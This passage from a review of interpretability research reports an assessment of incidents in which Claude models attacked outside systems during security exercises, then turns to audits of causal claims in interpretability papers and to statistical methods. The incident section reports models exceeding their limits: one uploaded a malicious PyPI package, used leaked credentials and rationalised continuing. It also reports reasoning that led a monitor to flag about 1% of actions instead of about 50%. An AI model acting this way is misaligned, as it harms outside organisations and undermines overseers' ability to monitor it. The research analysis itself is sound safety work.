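Anthropic has also used internal evidence to investigate real incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

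Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted such statements and reported that the models apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it called that claim too strong because the only evidence for it was what the models said they believed.

The new assessment's causal evidence comes from editing the transcripts. The investigators changed some text shortly before an important decision, let the model continue from there many times, and counted how often it took each action. They report no experiments that overwrote activations.

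| Model | Change to the transcript | What they counted | Comparison | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | More evidence that the internet was real | Continued towards the upload | about 45% | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the task's scope just before the decision | Stopped | 0% | 90% |
| Mythos 5 | Same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped | 0% | 40% |
| Internal research model | Real company's details made to look fake | Backed off within ten turns | 5.5% | 0% |
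| Internal research model | Statement in its reasoning that the target was real | Backed off within ten turns | 14% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the target was an established business | Acted against it | 69% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Banner forbidding access | Acted against it | 69% | 23% |

In the first row, the added evidence raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about as often. Because its behaviour was invariant under this change, its stated belief in a simulation can't be the whole explanation. The invariance broke down when the investigators added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet. The model then never used its original route to upload the package, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

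Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of evidence. It had already identified the company as real, so a business record did not change its behaviour, but a banner forbidding access did. These are small causal laws about inputs, and they are useful in practice because they suggest that this model needed clearer limits on what it was allowed to attack.

These laws are about particular moments in particular transcripts. The research model, for instance, had already been attacking outside systems for more than 400 steps, and its earlier actions may have made it more likely to continue. Inserting text also has side effects. A neutral sentence raised the research model's rate of backing off from 5.5% to 14%, so the table uses 14% as the baseline for the statement about the target.

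The internal evidence came only from readouts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the main tool, natural language autoencoders. One language model writes a paragraph describing an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and the descriptions can include invented details.

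For 234 actions, Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, but the descriptions for 44 of them (19%) indicated that it was real. A second readout, which compared activations with those that typically precede a given word, detected words of uncertainty such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation and at 8.2% in comparable text. The investigators regard these results as weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express.

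That seems right, and the 19% would be easier to interpret alongside the rate in an exercise that really was simulated. One description included the phrase "a real Stripe Checkout page", which might mean a genuine payment page or just one that loaded properly. In other descriptions, the model was building a justification for continuing. The investigators point out that the model was in fact writing an argument for continuing, so these descriptions may only summarise the text.

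For the research model, the researchers compared two sets of answers. They found stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack a real target but carried on with the task. They found no reliable signs in answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped. Ten cases is a small number, and the two sets of answers also differ in wording. A causal test would be to overwrite the activations that supposedly represent the belief that the target is real, and check whether the model's actions change.

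Anthropic trusts the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions more than the edited transcripts or the readouts, because researchers have the most experience interpreting the first two. That experience is a weak reason to trust them. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when the question was described as a private note. Its reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it saw the reasoning and about 50% when investigators removed it.

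### Error rates and new models

These cases don't show how often the tools are wrong. Researchers know that a graph has failed when it gives no satisfying insight, but a convincing graph or description that is false would look like a success. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, a report on the model's pre-release testing, had already stated that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive. Yet the tests before release didn't warn the company of misbehaviour as serious as the PyPI attack. This case doesn't show how many such warnings would be false alarms, or how many dangerous tendencies produce no warning.

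Estimating an error rate requires cases with a known answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a benchmark in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with natural language autoencoders did better than those without. This is a fairer test than a selected example, but a tendency deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

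It is also unclear which findings will hold for the next model. A commentary by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, invited by Anthropic, includes an independent replication of some of the J-lens findings in a model with public weights. *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt in a much older and smaller model. The method may need a larger model, or the failed attempt may have differed in some other way, and two results are too few to tell which.

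The incident assessment has more systematic evidence on this point, because the investigators gave the same transcripts to other Claude models. Given the transcript up to just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, Mythos 5 declined to proceed in about 23% of runs and the newer Claude Opus 5 in 100%. At the corresponding point in the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never declined. Someone who had tested Opus 5 only on the first transcript would have wrongly concluded that the problem was gone. Claude Mythos 5.1 was more consistent, declining in roughly 75% to 85% of runs on each of the three transcripts. The newer models were tested on only a single turn following another model's actions, so the results may not predict how they would behave from the start of a task.

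The internal evidence also did not show why Mythos 5 was worse than other models. The best clue came from a training experiment. The investigators compared the finished Mythos 5 with a version developed from the same half-trained copy but trained on more tasks designed to teach it to accept limits. The finished model averaged about 4.1 and the other version about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning.

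### Two laboratories change priorities

For years, many researchers hoped to reverse-engineer whole models. Two of the leading groups have since moved away from that goal. Google DeepMind's team described its change of approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team now starts with a safety problem, chooses a measurable task to stand in for it, and tries the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its reasoning. It develops more complex methods only if those fail. The team says curiosity-driven work can be very effective but can also lead to unproductive tangents, so it recommends a time limit and a practical test.

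*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), by the team's leader, cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet could tell that it was being tested. Simple steering worked better in that work than more complex methods, although steering has its own reliability problems. Nanda gave a more pessimistic reason for the pivot in an interview with Wiblin, saying that he sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking and that the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead.

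Anthropic followed a year later, with more emphasis on urgency. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research on models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that models are getting better at solving tasks without writing out their reasoning, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5.2, so reading what they do write out may catch fewer problems. Another is that there are more and more incidents to investigate.

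These reasons are about time and usefulness. They don't show that full reverse engineering is impossible, and Lindsey's reason would apply even if it were possible but slow.

One argument for continuing the research is that nobody can plan the most important discoveries around their uses. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had them. The comparison has some merit, but Newton and Darwin are famous successes, and plenty of research without an obvious use has remained useless.

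*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if researchers judge every tool by its practical score against simple methods that don't look inside the model, they will keep the tools that score well, whether or not those tools produce understanding. The essay gives natural language autoencoders as an example, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description. This matters for causal laws because a tool chosen for its score on one model has to be tested again on the next. If researchers knew why the tool worked, they might be able to predict when it would fail.

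New evidence also suggests that the original goal may be more achievable than it seemed. Much of the pessimism came from neurons that appeared to mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata went back to InceptionV1, an early image model in which almost no neuron in the last layer had seemed interpretable. After some ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the model's size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The essay also reports that language models with up to trillions of weights gave results similar to those for Qwen3-32B. These results are about what neurons respond to, and knowing that is still far from knowing how they combine to produce an answer.

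Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen by their function steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested for making models forget seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped to show how. All of these models had public weights. As testingthewaters notes about Goodfire's similar results, outsiders don't know whether such techniques work on the laboratories' private models, though at least some probably do.

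## Audits of the causal claims in published papers

Even when a model is private and outsiders can't repeat an experiment on it, they can check whether the paper's causal claims follow from what the researchers did. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked ten interpretability papers this way, looking for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a result to support a causal conclusion. For example, if patching some of a model's activations changes its answer from "Paris" to "Rome", researchers might conclude that the model normally uses those activations to find the city. That conclusion requires the assumption that the patch didn't activate a pathway that is normally inactive.

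### Ten papers, then thirty

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers to cover circuit discovery, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. Probing means training a simple classifier to find a concept in the activations, and some researchers then ablate what the classifier found. One coder answered four questions about each paper.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give its basis? | None did both; 2 made an explicit claim without a basis, and 8 implied one |
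| Does the main text state the assumptions? | None had a dedicated section; 6 discussed some, and 4 stated none |
| Does the paper test whether they could be false? | None did; 3 partly examined how sensitive the results were |
| Does a validation score take the place of the assumptions? | Yes in 5, partly in 3, no in 2 |

Validation scores include a circuit's faithfulness and its interchange intervention accuracy. A high score shows that the interventions had the expected effect, but other mechanisms might have produced the same effect. The two papers that distinguished scores from assumptions were both written to expose misleading results. One of them, by Makelov and colleagues, covers directions that only seem to matter.

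Some of the audit's verdicts are debatable. Lin and Liu recorded no falsification test in the paper on GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit by Wang and colleagues. But that paper describes a search for sets of heads that would show the circuit to be incomplete, and reports a gap of 87%. This search looks very much like a test of one of the assumptions Lin and Liu list.

Two coders then independently classified 30 papers and also found no dedicated section on assumptions. However, they had only the titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they would have missed any section that the abstract didn't mention. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the full papers.

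The coders agreed on only 57% of the papers about how far the authors had disclosed their assumptions. Given how often each coder used each label, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 42%. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.26

The coders disagreed about whether an informal remark on limitations counts as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu argue that this strengthens their case, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to recognise. The disagreement could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear. Agreement was higher, with a kappa of 0.43, on whether a paper gave a validation score in place of assumptions. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers did this, depending on how the disagreements were settled.

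Lin and Liu acknowledge that a small, hand-picked sample can't show how common the problem is. It also can't show that the papers' conclusions are wrong, since an unstated assumption can still be true.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed far more papers in much less depth. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explaining AI models, from three large conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% of the papers formally defined what an explanation should achieve, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. In 25 spot checks, the model's answers matched the researchers' 88% of the time. But only 19% of the papers were about mechanistic interpretability, and the survey recorded the papers' claims without judging whether the evidence supported them.

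### What each method takes for granted

Lin and Liu name twelve assumptions, and it isn't hard to think of ways each could fail.

| Method | Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen components cover every causal route | Backup heads supply the name when the name movers are missing |
| | The patch activates no dormant route | A unit that is silent on every natural input fires and changes the answer |
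| | The measure captures the property of interest | The margin rises only because the patch lowered the score for "Rome" |
| Sparse autoencoders | The features are the model's own units | Another autoencoder describes the same activations equally well with different features |
| | Features don't split into simpler ones | "Einstein" splits into "scientist", "Germany" and others |
| | Each feature stands for one concept | A "tower" feature also responds to chess pieces |
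| | The features include everything causally relevant | The model uses information that the autoencoder failed to reproduce |
| Causal abstraction | The match with the algorithm survives interventions | It holds when a researcher patches two units together but not when they patch one |
| | The search finds real matches | A flexible map also fits a network with random weights |
| Probing with ablation | The concept sits in a few neurons or directions | It is spread over thousands, so ablating ten does nothing |
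| | Ablation removes the whole concept | A second copy remains elsewhere |
| | The change in behaviour is due to the concept | The ablation also damaged the model's grammar |

Few claims need all of their method's assumptions, and some need hardly any. Lin and Liu borrow their standard from economics, where researchers often can't run the experiment they want and need assumptions to estimate any causal effect from their data. Interpretability researchers usually can run the experiment, so the assumptions start to matter when a claim goes further than the experiment's result, for instance from "this patch changes the answer" to "this is how the model finds the answer".

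### One claim about the Eiffel Tower

Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers work out a claim's scope by naming the quantity that would answer the question (the estimand), the interventions the claim covers, and the set of explanations the evidence can't separate (the equivalence class).

Suppose a researcher tests the claim that head 7 in layer 9 of a model retrieves the Eiffel Tower's city. They ask for the tower's location in 20 different ways, each time replacing the head's output with its average over prompts about other landmarks. The margin for "Paris" over "Rome" falls from 5 to 2 on average.

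- **Quantity:** the average fall in this margin on prompts of this kind, estimated here at 3.
- **Interventions:** replacing this one head's output with that average. Zeroing the head, or changing other heads at the same time, might give a different result.
- **Explanations left standing:** the head may look up the city itself. It may copy "Paris" from an earlier MLP that looked it up. Or it may only register that the landmark is French and raise the scores of all French cities.

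All three explanations are compatible with a fall of 3, so the word "retrieves" isn't justified yet. The researcher could test the explanation about French cities by measuring the margin for "Paris" over "Lyon", which should stay the same after the head is removed if the head raises both scores equally. Path patching could distinguish the other two explanations. The researcher would replace only the earlier MLPs' input to this head with their output on a prompt about Big Ben. A head that copies should then favour "London", while one that looks up the city itself should still favour "Paris".

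How many of these experiments are worth running depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that different tasks need different degrees of certainty about the explanation. The result as it stands is enough for someone who only wants to make the model less sure of "Paris" on such prompts, but not for someone who wants to change the city where the model places the tower without affecting other French landmarks.

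*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) makes a similar point about attention heads in general. It argues that researchers need matched interventional tests before assigning a head a meaningful role, even if the head is important to a behaviour, carries readable information about it, and has an effect that they can remove and restore.

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot audit of 186 claims in 50 papers, using Pearl's three levels of association, intervention and counterfactuals. About half (53.5%) could be read as belonging to a higher level than the method supported. A typical case was a patching experiment that the paper described as finding "the circuit", which suggests there is only one.

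This figure is uncertain because a language model did most of the coding. When seven models repeated it with fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The coding rules also treated "may encode" the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues say they measured how readers could interpret the wording, and that the underlying findings may be sound.

### A guarantee for an average score

Once researchers have defined a quantity, they still have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, supplies statistics for this step. They work for any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a lost margin that a patch restores, with values outside that range cut off. The researcher states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and how often each should count. The guarantee is then about a single number:

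certified quantity = average score over the stated inputs and interventions

If a researcher fixes the number of tests, n, in advance and accepts a 5% risk of error, a standard bound puts the true average within √(ln 40 / (2n)) of the measured one. For 1,000 tests, that is ±0.043.

In practice, people check results as they come in and are tempted to stop when the score looks good, which makes them more likely to be misled by chance. Asiaee's simplest remedy divides the 5% risk among all possible stopping points. The share for stopping after n tests is proportional to 1/n², so the shares add up to 5% even if the series is endless. The researcher can then stop at any time, but the margin of error at 1,000 tests grows to 0.095.

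A more efficient version is based on betting. For each value m that the true average might have, imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that m is wrong:

money after a test = money before it × (1 + stake × (score − m))

The gambler chooses each stake using only earlier results. If the true average is m, the game is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. If it does reach £20, the researcher can rule out m, however often they looked. When the scores vary little, the researcher can rule out wrong values quickly. In 500 simulated evaluations that stopped as soon as they could exclude a chosen value, the 95% interval still contained the true average 96.6% of the time.

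Asiaee tried this on circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. After 2,000 tests, the margin of error was about 0.005 with betting and 0.070 without it. For a circuit of 13 heads, 102 tests were enough to certify that restoring the circuit recovers at least 90% of the lost margin on average.

A circuit of only the three name movers needed 110. It passes even though it leaves out the heads that detect the repeated name, probably because the name movers' clean outputs already include the effect of those heads. Both certificates are valid, but they don't show which circuit better explains how the model finds the name.

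The result also depends heavily on the stated interventions. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer and compared the smaller network with the original while swapping activations between images. When each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify at least 90% agreement. At a 50% chance, they agreed only 69% of the time. A paper that reported "certified fidelity above 90%" without the swap rate would omit the most important condition.

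Researchers may also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they reweight the results. If a type of intervention makes up 10% of the stated population but 40% of the tests, each of its results gets a weight of one quarter. In Asiaee's matched comparison, this method kept the estimates valid, but plain random sampling typically needed fewer tests both to certify a good network and to rule out a bad one. Researchers who scan all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and report the best one must also correct for that selection, for example by cutting the permitted risk of error for each head from 5% to 0.035%.

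Asiaee says that the method deals with estimation, not identification. It also certifies only one analysis at a time, and other reasonable analyses might have led to a different conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a pre-registered test of this problem. Pairs of defensible analyses of the same model on the same task led to different claims about the circuit 73% of the time. The most common claim, from 41% of the analyses, was that the behaviour comes from a distributed set of components in early layers. The second most common, from 28%, was that it comes from a sparse set in late layers. Repeating either analysis would make its answer more precise but would not resolve the disagreement.

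### Reporting standards

Lin and Liu want the abstract to state whether a paper makes a causal claim and what supports it. They want the main text to number the assumptions, test each one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed. Joshi and colleagues provide a checklist on which researchers also state the alternatives they have not ruled out and the point beyond which the claim no longer applies.

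The most detailed recent proposal is by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They ask researchers to ablate the chosen components, to ablate everything else, and to compare both results with those for random components of the same number. Researchers should also swap activations between inputs, repeat the analysis with other random seeds, settings and paraphrases, and publish the unfavourable results along with the rest. To measure side effects, they propose:

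specificity = effect on the target behaviour / total effect on the target and all control behaviours

The specificity score depends partly on how many control behaviours are tested. If an intervention has an effect of 3 on its target and 0.5 on each of two control behaviours, its specificity is 3/4, or 0.75. With ten such controls, the same intervention would score 3/8, or 0.375. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same controls. Barez and colleagues warn that the thresholds for success may be arbitrary and that running the full set of tests requires a lot of resources.

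*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and probing, on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability. None meets all three standards. Rating whole families is rather coarse, though, because papers that use the same method can differ in how careful their claims are.

Checklists for single papers also can't resolve conflicts between papers. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third study found that each was partly right and that their methods had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, negative results and criticism, from which guidelines could develop like those in biology and medicine, such as minimum reporting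 rules for gene-expression experiments. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Lin and Liu have the same worry about boilerplate, and it seems justified because "we assume that the circuit is complete" is easy to paste into any paper.

### When a method already works

Joshi and colleagues take seriously the objection that this scrutiny is unnecessary if a method works. They cite concepts extracted from a chess program that improved grandmasters' play, and steering vectors that make models refuse requests. Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach rests on much the same idea. Deep learning itself also developed this way, with working methods first and theory later.

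Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one set of cases may not carry over to others. For example, an edit to a model may fail when the prompt is rephrased. Success on a test task shows something about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test but fail in use. Users who know which assumption a method depends on know what to check and what kind of failure to expect.

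Moshkovitz and colleagues add that the comparison with deep learning is misleading, because early deep learning had clear measures of progress and explanation methods mostly don't. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% said that explanation methods had helped them significantly, and 44% said they had trouble knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

The reply is right about the risk but doesn't show that formal guarantees are the remedy. A guarantee depends on assumptions about the data that can also fail once a model is in use. Joshi and colleagues concede that nobody has yet tested whether their framework predicts failures, and they accept that extensive testing under varied conditions partly serves the same purpose as a guarantee.

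A guarantee is more valuable when a failure would be hard to notice. Users will complain if a steering vector stops making a chatbot polite. But if a monitor for deception stops working, its reports may look exactly like those for an honest model, so its developers need to know beforehand which changes would break it.
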